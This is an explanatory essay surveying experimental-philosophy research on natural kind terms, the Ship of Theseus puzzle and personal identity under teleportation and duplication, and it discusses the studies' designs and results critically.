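Most people who buy a gold ring couldn't tell gold from a good imitation, but they don't want their word "gold" to cover the imitation. They rely on jewellers and chemists to tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. A community can use a word for something specific even if only a few members can identify it, as long as everyone else is willing to defer to them.

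Deference goes naturally with the deep-structure view, since scientists are the people who investigate deep structure. But the two can conflict when there is more than one deep structure. Jylkkä points out that cats may share a line of descent, a genome and a physical makeup, and that speakers, or possibly experts, choose which of these determines whether something is a cat. Until someone chooses, what the word "cat" applies to may not be fully settled, and an expert who chooses is making a decision about the word rather than reporting a discovery about cats.

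It is less clear that people defer to experts about water, which they talked about for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition. Tobia and colleagues consider the objection that "water" is like "ribosome", a word whose ordinary use reveals little about its meaning because most people depend on specialists for it. But if speakers in 1750 deferred about water, they deferred to experts who didn't yet know what it was made of.

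The experiments in favour of two senses don't rule out deference either. Each of Tobia and colleagues' lookalike stories ends with scientists reporting that the new thing belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference matters only for scientific classification. Someone who deferred entirely to these scientists could choose the long answer by repeating what they said. The report may also have suggested the two-senses answer to people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of it.

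Jylkkä reports that two experiments he ran with Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja supported the deep-structure view over the two-senses view. But evidence that people follow deep structure usually fits the deference view too, because scientists who announce that a liquid isn't H2O provide both a fact about the liquid and an expert opinion about what to call it. To find out whether people follow the fact or the opinion, researchers need a story in which scientists change one without changing the other.

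Suppose people first read that a liquid looks like water but consists of XYZ, and that chemists don't count it as water. Some then learn that the chemists made a mistake and the liquid is H2O. Others learn that the liquid is indeed XYZ, but that chemists have voted to count XYZ as a kind of water. Astronomers did something like this in reverse in 2006, when they stopped counting Pluto as a planet without discovering that they had mistaken it for a different object.

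| View | Chemists discover that the liquid is H2O | Chemists vote to count XYZ as water |
|---|---|---|
| Two senses | The everyday answer was already "water"; the chemical answer becomes "water" | Neither answer changes |
| Deep structure | The answer becomes "water" | The answer stays "not water" |
| Deference | The answer becomes "water" | The answer becomes "water" |

The vote is the decisive test of deference. If people changed their answer after it, they would be deferring to the experts rather than judging by composition. If they didn't, we would still need to know whether they had also accepted, before any announcement, that XYZ was literally water in an everyday sense. To support the two-senses view, they would have to agree strongly with both claims about XYZ, and much more strongly than they agree that a toy duck is a duck in a sense or that a man who is 5 feet 11 is both tall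 and not tall.

In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter recommend testing theories against how people use words rather than their opinions about what words refer to. Researchers could ask participants to describe what the astronauts drank and see whether they write "water". Koch and Wiegmann object that open answers like these are notoriously hard to interpret, and someone may write "water" just because it is the shortest description available. But it would be informative if people freely wrote "water" both before and after the vote, whatever they said when asked directly.

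The results might also differ from word to word, and Devitt and Porter doubt that one theory fits all kind terms. In Tobia and colleagues' first experiment, 68 percent of people chose the two-senses answer for gold, but only 42 percent did for tigers. The ten-country study of essentialism found a sharper contrast. According to Mazzuca and colleagues, Indonesian and Indian participants gave more essentialist answers than Americans about lemons that an explosion had changed into something like oranges, but less essentialist answers about a liquid that only looked and tasted like water.

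## Boats and other artifacts whose parts are replaced

People may want to ask a chemist whether a strange liquid is water, but it makes more sense to ask whoever built a strange vehicle whether it is a boat. Kelemen and Carey argue in *The Essence of Artifacts* that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an artifact is, as a hidden essence does for tigers and gold. On their view, something is a coffee mug because somebody made it to hold coffee, which also explains why it has a closed bottom and isn't made of ice. It is still a mug when it is full of pencils, because nobody made it for that purpose.

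Most of the experiments that Kelemen and Carey review support the view that people classify an artifact by what its maker intended, rather than by its form or current use. In one, Rips described an object that had the features of an umbrella but whose creator had meant it to be a lampshade, and adults judged that it was a lampshade. In other studies, adults said that an object made for tea was a teapot, even though people now used it to water flowers. Children who think that Keil's coffeepot became a birdfeeder may be following the same rule, since the doctors who rebuilt it meant it to feed birds.

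In 1992, however, Malt and Johnson found that a suitable intention isn't always enough to make something a boat. They described a rubber sphere made and sold to carry people over water, for work or recreation. It has a large suction cup to keep it in place, and a team of dolphins pulls it. Participants did not think it was a boat.

Kelemen and Carey reply that people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object. Participants know that there are better ways to build a boat, so they may not have believed that anyone would design one like this. That is possible, but the reply makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever people disregard the intention in a story, a defender of the theory can say that they didn't believe it. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the sphere was for would help to test this explanation.

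Paul Bloom's 1996 version of the theory can explain the result more easily. He suggested that something is a boat if we can best explain it as a successful attempt to make a boat, rather than as an attempt to serve a boat's function. A participant could then believe that the sphere's makers wanted it to carry people over water but set out to make something other than a boat.

Kelemen and Carey point out that adults rarely need an essence placeholder for artifacts, because they already know what chairs and cups are for. So two people can know exactly how the sphere works, who made it and why, and still disagree about whether it is a boat. They can't hope that an expert will settle the question by examining the inside of the sphere, as they could if they were unsure about a strange animal.

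### One ship becomes two

People seem to consider an artifact's kind when deciding whether it is still the same individual. In Marchak's *Children's and adults' understanding of the persistence of individual artifacts* (2016), neither children nor adults systematically judged an artifact to be the same individual after its kind had changed, though seven-year-olds and adults did judge animals to be the same individuals after such a change. In the best-known puzzle about artifacts, however, the kind never changes.

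According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of the hero Theseus by replacing its old timbers with new ones, and philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined that somebody had kept all the old planks and put them back together in the same order. There would then be two ships. If D is the ship that Theseus sailed, R is the repaired ship and O is the ship with the old planks, each of these claims seems true:

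1. R is D, because a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks.
2. O is D, because a ship survives disassembly and reassembly.
3. If R is D and O is D, then R is O.
4. R is not O, because there are two ships.

Any three of these claims can be true together, but all four can't be. The first two rest on principles we use all the time. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a wall that gradually gets new bricks and a watch that someone takes apart to clean. We would normally say that each is still the same object afterwards.

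Philosophers disagree about how serious the puzzle is. In the 1970s, Brian Smart said that the repaired ship was obviously the original and that our existing rules for identity were enough to show this. Theodore Scaltsas thought that the two principles had no fixed order of priority, because they conflict so rarely in everyday life that our intuitions aren't precise enough to decide between them. If Smart is right about how people think, most people who hear the story should give the same answer.

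### Two friends borrow a rowboat

*The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2020) reported what people in 22 countries thought about a boat whose parts are replaced. In the vignette, John builds a rowboat and names it Drifter. Over thirty years he replaces every plank and stores the old ones in his shed. He then uses his old plans to build a second boat from the original planks. Two friends who want to borrow Drifter disagree about which boat it is. Suzy thinks it is the repaired boat, because replacing the planks was just normal maintenance, while Andy thinks it is the boat with the original planks. Participants had to say which friend they agreed with.

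Of the 2,426 people who correctly answered a question about the facts of the story, 64 percent agreed with Suzy. The figure was 82 percent in Italy and 50 percent in Mongolia. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71 percent agreed with Andy. In most places where Suzy's answer was more popular, 60 to 70 percent of people chose it.

Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies identify objects more by their material, and people in industrialized societies more by their form. They cite earlier research in which Yucatec Maya speakers classified objects by material and English speakers by shape. But only 56 Nasa took part, and the answers of the one other traditional group, 38 Bedouins in Israel, did not differ reliably from an even split. The samples also differed in whether people were students and whether they answered on paper or online.

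The people in the minority don't seem to have been guessing. On a scale from 0 to 100, average certainty was about 79 among people who gave either answer. People who did better on a three-question test of reflective thinking were also more evenly divided. Seventy-six percent of those who got no questions right chose the repaired boat, compared with 58 percent of those who got all three right.

Rose and colleagues concluded that people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights. They also said people across cultures were ambivalent. Campdelacreu and colleagues object that this confuses disagreement between people with conflict within a person. Someone who agrees with Suzy accepts claim 1 and rejects claim 2, and someone who agrees with Andy does the reverse, so neither contradicts themselves.

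Campdelacreu and colleagues compare this to the debate about who writes the novels published under the pen name Elena Ferrante. Some people think the author is the historian Marcella Marmo, and others think it is the writer Domenico Starnone. Both groups have some evidence, but nobody concludes that there is a puzzle about identity. The participants' high confidence might even suggest that most of them felt no conflict.

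Campdelacreu and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to ask people first about something like the wall, then about something like the watch, and only then about the two boats. People who accepted both principles in the easy cases and still confidently chose one boat would be ranking one principle above the other. However, reminding people of both principles just before they judge the boats could make them more ambivalent.

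### Letting people answer "both"

A simpler way to look for ambivalence is to let people express it. *Two Ships of Theseus* (Dranseika, 2024) describes five studies with 542 British and American participants in total. Participants could say that Drifter was the repaired boat, the boat with the original planks, both, or neither. In every study, "both" was the most common answer, chosen by 44 to 71 percent of participants. Only 3 to 7 percent chose "neither".

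Participants then had to say which boat was the better candidate. The table gives the percentages for this forced choice.

| Study | Story | How the "both" answer began | Repaired boat | Original parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drifter, for an outing | "There is a sense in which" | 66 | 34 |
| 2 | Drifter, for a museum | "There is a sense in which" | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | Drifter, for an outing | "I feel inclined to say" | 67 | 33 |
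| 4 | Short story about a ship | "I feel inclined to say" | 32 | 68 |
| 5 | Short story about a ship | "It makes sense to say" | 43 | 57 |

The first study used the same vignette as Rose and colleagues, and its result of 66 percent is close to what they found among British and American participants. In the second study, the friends want to borrow Drifter for a maritime museum, which will show it alongside the first rowboats that other local hobbyists built. Dranseika made this change because the philosopher David Wiggins had suggested that someone looking for a relic and someone looking for a working ship might pick out different things. With the museum story, the repaired boat no longer had a majority. With 100 people in each study, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2 percent of the time, but Dranseika did not randomly assign people to the two stories.

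The museum may not have changed people's opinion about which boat is Drifter. They may have been thinking about which boat the museum would want. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, mention a shop that sold cufflinks made of wood from the seats of Tiger Stadium, with a certificate of authenticity. A baseball fan can treasure the wood without thinking that the cufflinks are a seat. Marchak also found that people can judge an object's worth separately from its identity. When a celebrity had owned an artifact before its parts were replaced, adults thought that more of its worth persisted, but their judgments about its identity didn't change.

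In the third study, 67 percent chose the repaired boat, but in the fourth, 68 percent chose the original parts. The "both" answer had the same wording in each, so the story must have made the difference, but the stories differ in many ways. In the short one, the ship *Theseus* dates from 1900 and gradually gets new parts, and in 2020 some enthusiasts reassemble the old ones. Nobody in it wants to go out on the water. It also leaves out Suzy, who points out that the repairs were normal maintenance, and John, who owned and looked after Drifter the whole time. Some of Dranseika's participants mentioned this kind of history when they explained their answers about Drifter, such as the work and love that John had put into the boat.

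The lack of an outing can't be the whole explanation, because the museum story also lacks one and produced an even split. Researchers would need to change one detail at a time to find out which details matter. By comparison, the wording of the "both" answer had little effect on the forced choice. The first and third studies gave nearly the same result, and the difference between the fourth and fifth was small enough to be due to chance.

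The choices of people who had answered "both" reversed along with the overall result. When they had to pick one boat, 27 percent of them picked the original parts in the first and third studies, but 71 percent did in the fourth. In the first study, their median confidence in that choice was 65 percent, compared with 90 percent for people who had chosen a single boat from the start. The average of 79 that Rose and colleagues found could therefore easily come from a mixture of people who are sure and people who are torn.

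As in the experiments about water, some people may have chosen "both" simply because it was an option or because of the phrase "a sense in which". In the Drifter story, 44 percent chose "both" when the wording was "I feel inclined to say", which is closer to what ambivalence means. This was not reliably more than the 34 percent who chose the repaired boat.

An earlier study by Marchak and Hall avoids the problem because it didn't offer "both" as an answer. In 2019, they told adults about an original ship called X and asked separately whether the ship with the old planks was X and whether the ship with the new planks was X. When Dranseika reanalysed the answers of 52 participants, 22 (42 percent) had agreed that both ships were X. Another 39 percent agreed only for the ship with the old planks, and 17 percent only for the one with the new planks. It seems likely, then, that at least two in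 five English speakers are drawn to both answers when they read a story like this. We can't assume the same about the Nasa, or about anyone else who could choose only between Suzy and Andy.

The explanations people gave for answering "both" suggest that some were ambivalent and others saw a double meaning. One person wrote "this one fizzled my brain", while another said that it depended on whether the whole boat or its materials counted as the boat. None suggested that Drifter was in two places at once, although participants in some studies have said this about a person. Therefore, few of them, if any, were rejecting claim 4 and treating the two boats as one.

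### Creatures, paperweights and toy trucks

In experiments by Geoffrey Hall in 1998, and by Noles and Bloom in 2006, people's answers depended on what kind of thing had its parts replaced. Rips and Hespos report that adults and seven-year-olds judged the one with the new parts to be the original when it was a starfish-like creature, but chose the one with the old parts when it was a star-shaped paperweight. This makes sense if people think a paperweight can survive being taken apart but an animal can't. For the creature, they can resolve the puzzle by rejecting claim 2.

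The answer about the paperweight is the opposite of what most people said about Drifter, even though both objects are artifacts. People also preferred the old parts when Marchak and Hall (2022), in *Children's Understanding of Proper Names and Descriptions*, acted out the puzzle with toys in front of 60 undergraduates and 60 children aged five and six. Each toy had three parts. With a truck, for example, the experimenter replaced the parts one at a time with identical ones, put the old parts back together next to it, and then asked about each truck separately.

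The answers depended on what she had first called the truck. If she had said "This is Tommy", children and adults usually said that only the truck with the old parts was Tommy. If she had said "This is my truck", they usually agreed that both were her truck. This is consistent, because she owned all the parts and a person can own two trucks. In a third version, she said that the truck was called "My Truck". Adults and an additional group of seven-year-olds treated this as a name and applied it to one truck, but the younger children still applied it to both.

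In 2019, Marchak and Hall found that adults were equally willing to call either ship "Theseus' ship" if both belonged to Theseus. So some people in other experiments may say "both" because they are thinking of a description, such as "John's rowboat", that fits both boats. But Drifter is a proper name, so this can't easily explain why so many of Dranseika's participants chose "both".

Almost none of the adults were torn about Tommy. The toy truck had no long history of use or repair, and participants had just watched the old parts come off and go back together, much as when a watch is taken apart for cleaning. In the Drifter case, the planks spent years in a shed while the other boat stayed in use. So people can largely agree about one version of the puzzle and split over another, even when the same four claims apply to both.

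### The boat that still works

People may also care which boat does what the original did. Rose (2014), in *Persistence through function preservation*, added a detail to an earlier version of the Drifter story. In one condition, participants read that the original rowboat had worked perfectly and that the repaired one still did. In another, they read that the boat with the original planks still worked perfectly. In a third, they read nothing about how well the boats worked.

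Rose also wrote similar stories about an organism called Gollywag and a rock called Zenyte. John replaces their parts while experimenting on them and later reassembles the old parts. In these stories, the function was to relieve John's eczema when he handled the organism or rock. The table shows the average ratings of 320 people on a scale from 1 (the version with new parts is the original) to 7 (the version with old parts is the original).

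| | New parts keep the function | No information about function | Old parts keep the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

In all three stories, people favoured whichever version kept the function. Without information about function, the average was close to the midpoint of 4. The organism and the rowboat had nearly the same average in that condition, which is surprising given the difference Hall found between a creature and a paperweight. Perhaps readers who could imagine John reassembling an organism no longer thought that taking it apart would kill it.

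Rose concludes that people think a thing survives as long as it keeps its purpose. *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, by Tobia, Rose and Schaffer, later reported four studies designed to separate function from value judgments, such as whether a change made the thing better. They concluded that function directly affected what people said about survival and that value judgments did not.

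But a function can also be evidence of some other property. If only one of the two rocks relieves eczema, a reader might suppose that only that rock has kept some ingredient of the original. The same problem arose with the bee that looks like a spider but still makes honey. The rowboat case also has a practical explanation, since Suzy and Andy want to go on an outing and would be better off with the boat that works.

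Rose argues that philosophers should ignore people's intuitions about which objects survive, because the intuitions depend on seeing purposes everywhere in nature. The argument is more convincing for the rock than for the boat. A rock has no purpose, but John built Drifter to go out on the water. Someone who takes that into account when deciding which boat is Drifter isn't making a mistake about nature.

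### The stronger causal chain

In 2006, Rips, Blok and Newman proposed a general theory of how people decide whether something is the same individual. Their causal-continuer model, which draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, says that the later stages of an object must grow out of its earlier stages through a strong enough chain of causes. If several things qualify, the one with the strongest connection is the original. We can write this as

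x is the original if c(x) ≥ t, and c(x) > c(y) for every rival y

where c is the strength of a thing's causal connection to the original and t is the minimum strength that counts. There is no requirement that any of the original material survive.

Rips, Blok and Newman gave participants a story about a machine that copies an object's particles, destroys the originals and assembles the copies somewhere else. In one version, the object was a lion named Fred. When all the particles were copies of Fred's, participants said the result was still Fred in over 90 percent of their answers. The figure fell below 50 percent when some of the particles were copies from a tiger or from another lion. A lion that is partly a copy of another lion would still look and act like a lion, so participants seem to have cared about where the copies came from.

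The model explains why the wall and the watch are easy cases. Each has only one candidate, with a strong enough connection to the original. The model also fits the starfish-like creature, since taking an animal apart stops the biological processes that link its earlier and later stages. With Drifter, both boats have a good causal connection to the original. The repaired boat came from it through thirty years of maintenance, and the other boat has the original wood, which John put back in its old arrangement using the old plans. According to the model, only the boat with the stronger connection can be Drifter, so claims 1 and 2 can't both be true once there are two boats.

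This avoids the contradiction but has an odd consequence. If the connection through the old planks is the stronger one, the boat on the water is Drifter until John finishes reassembling the old planks in his shed. It then stops being Drifter, although nobody has touched it.

A bigger problem for the model as psychology is that it provides no way to compare thirty years of maintenance with a pile of original planks. Without a measure of c, the model can fit a majority for either boat. It also has difficulty explaining why people's answers changed when John's friends wanted a museum exhibition instead of an outing. John has repaired and rebuilt the same boats in both stories, so c should be the same. And if the two connections were equally strong, the formula would imply that neither boat is Drifter, an answer that hardly any of Dranseika's participants gave.

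Rips and Hespos think that people keep track of an object and its material separately, and may follow a different chain of causes for each. If so, one chain leads from Drifter to the repaired boat and another leads from Drifter's wood to the planks in the shed. Someone who answers "both" may be following both chains, and the reason for borrowing the boat may affect which one people follow when they have to choose.

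## Persons who are teleported, copied or divided

The puzzle about John's boat has higher stakes when it is about a person, because the answer can determine whether somebody has died. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teleporter. He presses a button, and a machine on Earth records the state of his whole body, then destroys the body. A second machine on Mars uses the record to build a perfect copy from new matter. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button. He may be Parfit, or Parfit may have died and been replaced by someone exactly like him.

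Parfit then changed the story so that the scanner leaves his body unharmed. He steps out on Earth and can talk to the man on Mars, whom he calls his Replica. Parfit thought the Replica was clearly somebody else. When Parfit pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing, and he will live for forty years after Parfit dies.

The changed story makes trouble for the simple one. If D is the man who pressed the button, E is the man who steps out on Earth and M is the man on Mars, each of these claims has something in its favour:

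1. M is D, because he has D's memories, character and bodily form.
2. E is D, because all he did was stand in a scanner.
3. If M is D and E is D, then M is E.
4. M is not E, because there are two men.

As with Drifter, the four claims can't all be true. Claim 3 follows from the transitivity of identity: if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Claim 1 seems easiest to give up, but the man on Mars came into existence in the same way in both stories. If he isn't Parfit when the scanner leaves Parfit alive, it is hard to see how destroying a body on another planet could turn him into Parfit. So anyone who gives up claim 1 but would happily use the simple teleporter has to accept that who the man on Mars is depends partly on what happened to someone else.

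### What has to continue

Philosophers disagree about what must continue for a person to survive. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, describes the two main views. According to psychological theories, a later person is you if a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and lasting traits, links the two of you. According to animalism, a later person is you if they are the same living organism. Others have proposed that the brain or an immaterial soul must continue.

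The psychological chain answers an objection by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. He imagined an officer who remembers being flogged as a boy for stealing an apple. The officer later becomes an old general, who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If identity depended on direct memory alone, the boy would be the officer and the officer would be the general, but the boy would not be the general. Overlapping memories solve this problem by linking the general to the boy through the officer. But the chain can also fork, as it does when the scanner copies Parfit and leaves him alive.

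The table shows who the original person is afterwards, according to each criterion. In the third story, surgeons move only the cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought, and the old body stays alive without it.

| What has to continue | Simple teleporter | Scanner leaves the original alive | Cerebrum moves to a new body | Each half of the brain gets a new body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living body | Nobody | The man on Earth | The old body | Neither |
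| Brain | Nobody | The man on Earth | The person in the new body | A tie |
| Memory and character | The man on Mars | A tie | The person in the new body | A tie |
| Indivisible soul | Whoever has the soul | Whoever has the soul | Whoever has the soul | One at most |

Philosophers have dealt in several ways with cases where two candidates are equally close to the original person. Robert Nozick, whose theory inspired the causal-continuer model of boats and lions, thought that neither candidate is the original, who no longer exists. Others have suggested that two people shared one body all along. Parfit argued that psychological connection with the right kind of cause, rather than identity, is what matters in survival, and that a person can have this connection with two successors. According to Bioethics Today's *Head Transplants, Personal Identity, and Derek Parfit*, he thought there was no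 "deep fact" about whether you survive if your whole psychology moves to another body or a computer, and that such a continuation would be as good as survival.

### When one person arrives

Parfit wanted to know which criteria people actually use, so he was partly making a claim about psychology. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested that claim with stories about a man named Derek in the year 2450. In the simplest story, Derek enters a teleporter on Earth to visit his wife on Venus. The machine scans him, a figure steps out in her apartment, and the two hug. Meanwhile, a delivery person visits his mother on Mars, and his house on Earth is empty.

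Of the 50 people who read this, 86 percent said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother. In a shorter version, in which Derek fetches his shirt from Venus while a maid fetches his pants from Mars, 85 percent gave the corresponding answer. Most people evidently believe that Derek survives the trip. If they have understood how the machine works, their criterion for survival can't be the living body or the brain.

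They may not have thought much about the machine, though. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, had people imagine that scientists make a perfect copy of them, kill "the original you" and then wake the copy. This ends much as Derek's trip does, with one body gone and an exact duplicate alive. But of the 88 people who read the plainest version, only 11 percent said the copy was them, and 13 percent said both were. The rest chose "the original" or "neither".

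The two stories differ in several ways that could explain this. Derek's wife greets the new arrival as her husband, and nobody dies. The other story is about the reader and uses the words "copy" and "kill", and the duplicate is already lying there before the death. We can't tell which difference mattered most, but the agreement about Derek seems to depend on the story being about a journey.

Moving a mind to a computer would also resemble Derek's trip, except that the mind would not arrive in a human body. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes an experiment on a similar case by Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips. Participants read that surgeons had put Jack's brain in a robot, and they tended to say that the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept his memories. So they didn't require a human body, but the brain alone wasn't enough. Because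 the robot had Jack's brain in both versions of the story, the experiment can't show whether participants would also have accepted a computer that had only his memories as Jack.

Another experiment suggests that people think someone can remain the same person with little of the original brain. De Freitas and Rips describe a 2022 study by Finlay and Starmans, in which a man named Tom receives brain tissue from a dead donor to repair an injury. Most participants agreed that Tom's identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not when three quarters of it did. The remaining quarter may have mattered to them in itself, or they may have assumed that Tom's memories would survive as long as some of his brain did.

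### When the original is still there

People agree most clearly when a copy wakes up next to a living original. In the simplest version, 87 percent of De Freitas and Rips's participants said they were the original, and the remaining 13 percent said they were both.

Reading a description of what it is like to wake up as the copy changed some people's answers. In the description, the copy "feels just like you", as if you had switched bodies and were looking back at the old one. Across the versions with a living original and those with a dead one, 33 percent of people who read it identified with the copy alone, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. However, the description also included the sentence "You feel like you are here, in the copy's body", which comes close to telling people the answer.

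De Freitas and Rips think the original and the copy compete for a single place in people's minds, so that strengthening one weakens the other. They tested this by giving 176 people a scenario in which the original is killed and later brought back to life, with the copy's experience described in between. The share who identified with the copy alone fell from 32 to 16 percent. Of the 56 people who had first chosen the copy, 23 switched to "both", 19 stayed with the copy, 13 went back to the original and one chose "neither". The 13 who went back are good evidence of competition, but the 23 who switched to "both" apparently could identify with the original and the copy at once.

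Children seem to doubt that a duplicating machine copies everything. In a study by Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom (2012), five- and six-year-olds watched a staged duplication of a hamster. According to *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020), the children expected fewer of the hamster's mental properties than its bodily properties to carry over to the copy. They were even less likely to expect the copy to remember what had happened to the first hamster if the first hamster had a name.

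Weaver and Turri cite this study as evidence that people accept two originals, while De Freitas and Rips cite it as evidence that people prefer the first. The finding about memory fits the second interpretation better, since a child who thinks that only one hamster can remember yesterday probably thinks they are two different hamsters. It also raises a doubt about the experiments with adults. In the stories, the machine copies every memory, but some adults may not believe this any more than the children did.

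### Derek on Venus and Mars

In Weaver and Turri's other stories, nobody has a better claim than anyone else to be Derek. In one, he asks the teleporter to send him both to his wife on Venus and to his mother on Mars, and a figure steps out in each apartment. In a surgical version, doctors grow two new bodies from his cells and put half of his brain in each. In the remaining stories, he needs to fetch a shirt from Venus and pants from Mars, or in one case his infant daughter and son.

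The table gives percentages for the people who read about two Dereks. "Did both" means they said Derek hugged both women or fetched both things.

| Story | Readers | Derek did both | Derek was in both places | Agreed it was the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs his wife and his mother | 50 | 70 | 56 | 70 |
| Half his brain in each new body | 51 | 73 | 51 | 69 |
| Fetches clothes or children | 101 | 78 | 81 | not asked |
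| Fetches clothes after a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| Fetches clothes after gaining or losing weight | 100 | 77 | 88 | 78 |
| Short version with exact times | 48 | 70 | 79 | 88 |

Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgments don't follow the rule that one person can be in only one place at a time. Their control stories make it hard to dismiss these answers as careless or loose. When the maid fetched Derek's pants at his request, only 8 percent agreed that the same person had fetched the shirt and the pants. It also made no difference whether the two men spent a second or a week apart, or whether Derek was collecting clothes or his own children.

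But in all the stories about fetching things, the two men get back into the teleporter, and a single man steps out on Earth holding everything. This resembles a case in which Parfit thought there was only one person. He imagined dividing his mind during a mathematics exam to try two solutions at once, then reuniting it to write down the right answer. He thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, partly because they were soon back together. In the two stories where nobody reunites, only a little over half of the readers placed Derek in both locations. A version in which the two men never meet again and live separate lives would be a harder test.

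De Freitas and Rips, along with Woike and colleagues, describe answers like these as intransitive, but that doesn't quite fit everyone. Someone who thinks that the men on Venus and Mars are both Derek, and are the same person, holds an unusual but consistent view, because they reject claim 4, that there are two people. More than three quarters of the people who read about clothes and answered this question agreed that one person had fetched both. Hardly anyone seems to have thought that the two boats were one boat.

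Alternatively, some participants may have meant only that the two men were exactly alike. Schwenkler and colleagues raise this worry about much of the research on personal identity. Likeness can't easily explain why people said that Derek hugged his mother, since we don't usually say that a man did what his double did. But it may have increased agreement with the statements that used the words "same person". As with Phineas, researchers could ask how many people there were, in this case on Venus and Mars at 2:01 p.m. Anyone who answered "one" would clearly be talking about numerical identity.

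The words a story uses for a person can also favour an answer. Schwenkler and colleagues point out that a storyteller who uses a single pronoun for someone throughout has already described one individual. Weaver and Turri avoided this by introducing each new arrival as "a figure" or "a man". But the experiments about copying yourself used the phrase "the original you", which nearly settles the answer.

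### Who may share a bed with Derek's wife?

De Freitas and Rips suspected that people say "both" because they haven't considered the consequences. They gave 269 people a story in which one figure arrives at the house of Derek's friend and another at the house of his relative. Asked who was Derek, 62 percent said both. Other participants read that the two figures went home that evening, where Derek's wife was getting ready for bed. Asked who could get into bed with her, 57 percent said both.

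This is weak evidence that people don't mean what they say. The reported effect is statistically significant (p = .030), but that test compares "both" with only one of the other answers. If we compare the two percentages directly, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 40 percent of the time. "Neither" wasn't an option, so people who thought that Derek was gone had to pick an answer they disagreed with or say that they weren't sure. People may also object to the sleeping arrangements even if they think that both men are Derek.

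An earlier experiment with a practical question also produced many "both" answers. As De Freitas and Rips describe it, Protzko and colleagues (2023) had people imagine that surgeons swapped the brains of two women, Jane and Anne, and asked them whether Jane's mind or her body could use the gym membership Jane had paid for. The most common answer was both. However, sharing a gym membership does little harm, so people may have let both use it without having a firm view about who Jane was.

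In their last experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked people to imagine arriving at two houses at once and to describe what they saw, heard and smelled. People generally reported imagining a single point of view rather than two at once. De Freitas and Rips take this as a sign that we represent a person as a single individual even if we sometimes say otherwise. They also cite studies in which infants and adults had trouble tracking an object that split in two.

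But people can believe things they can't picture. De Freitas and Rips themselves mention that people can accept a fourth dimension without being able to imagine it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the limits of imagination than of whether people believe a person could be in two places.

### Dividing money between two successors

Derek's duplicates each receive everything he had, whereas in the experiments by Woike and colleagues, two people each receive only part of the original. Participants imagined that they were about to have an accident in hyperspace from which two people, A and B, would emerge. Five things could go to either person: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Whatever a person didn't inherit from the participant came from a random stranger of the same age and gender.

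In the first study, 704 Americans divided $100,000 of compensation between A and B before the accident took effect. They gave more to whoever had their memory and more to whoever had their psychology, and the other three factors had no reliable effect. The most common choice was an even split. When memory and psychology went to different people, more than half of participants divided the money roughly equally.

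An even split is hard to interpret because the participant may have identified with both people, identified with neither and wanted to be fair, or found the question too difficult. At least 87 participants said they were trying to make up for what one of the two had lost, which would favour the person less like them.

The second study made an even split impossible. A distant relative had left an inheritance that nobody could divide or sell, and 821 people chose whether A or B should have it. The results fit the equation

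log(P / (1 − P)) = −2.39 + 2.25m + 1.32p + 0.45b + 0.37f + 0.17g

where P is the probability of choosing B, and m, p, b, f and g are 1 if B has the participant's memory, psychology, body, friends and goods, and 0 if A does. Possessions again had no reliable effect. If B has only the memory and A has everything else, P is about 47 percent, so memory counted for about as much as the other four things put together. If B has both memory and psychology, P rises to about 76 percent, even though A has the body, the friends and the possessions.

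These results support a psychological criterion, but not everyone shares it. About a quarter of people would leave the inheritance to a person with neither their memory nor their psychology. People also found the choice harder when memory and psychology were in different people. Nozick would not have expected everyone to agree, because he thought each person could weigh these things differently and still be right about who they would be.

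After choosing, people rated several statements about what had happened to them. They agreed more that they had survived (average rating 3.42) than that they were the same person as before (2.02). This fits Parfit's distinction between survival and identity, but it also fits the possibility that people took "the same person" to mean "unchanged", since both successors had lost something to a stranger. People were divided over the statement "You are two people after the incident". In the first study, some strongly agreed and a larger number strongly disagreed.

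### Two ideas of a person

Tierney and colleagues argue that people have two concepts of a persisting person, one based on psychological traits and one closer to that of a living organism. This would explain why Bernard Williams could make readers identify with their memories in one story and with their body in another. Later experiments have partly reproduced this result. The philosopher Cleeveley (2024) defends a similar view about the word "I". He thinks it refers in one sense to a person who would survive the teleporter, and in another to an animal that would continue to exist in a persistent vegetative state.

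Tierney and colleagues tested their idea by varying how much people expected their own traits to change over time. Some participants read that the characteristics that make you who you are change radically around the end of college, and others read that these characteristics stay remarkably stable. In one study, 182 people then imagined that they had cheated on an exam, either a week ago or a year ago, and said how much punishment they deserved now. Those who had read about radical change thought they deserved less punishment than those who had read about stability, but only when they imagined cheating a year ago.

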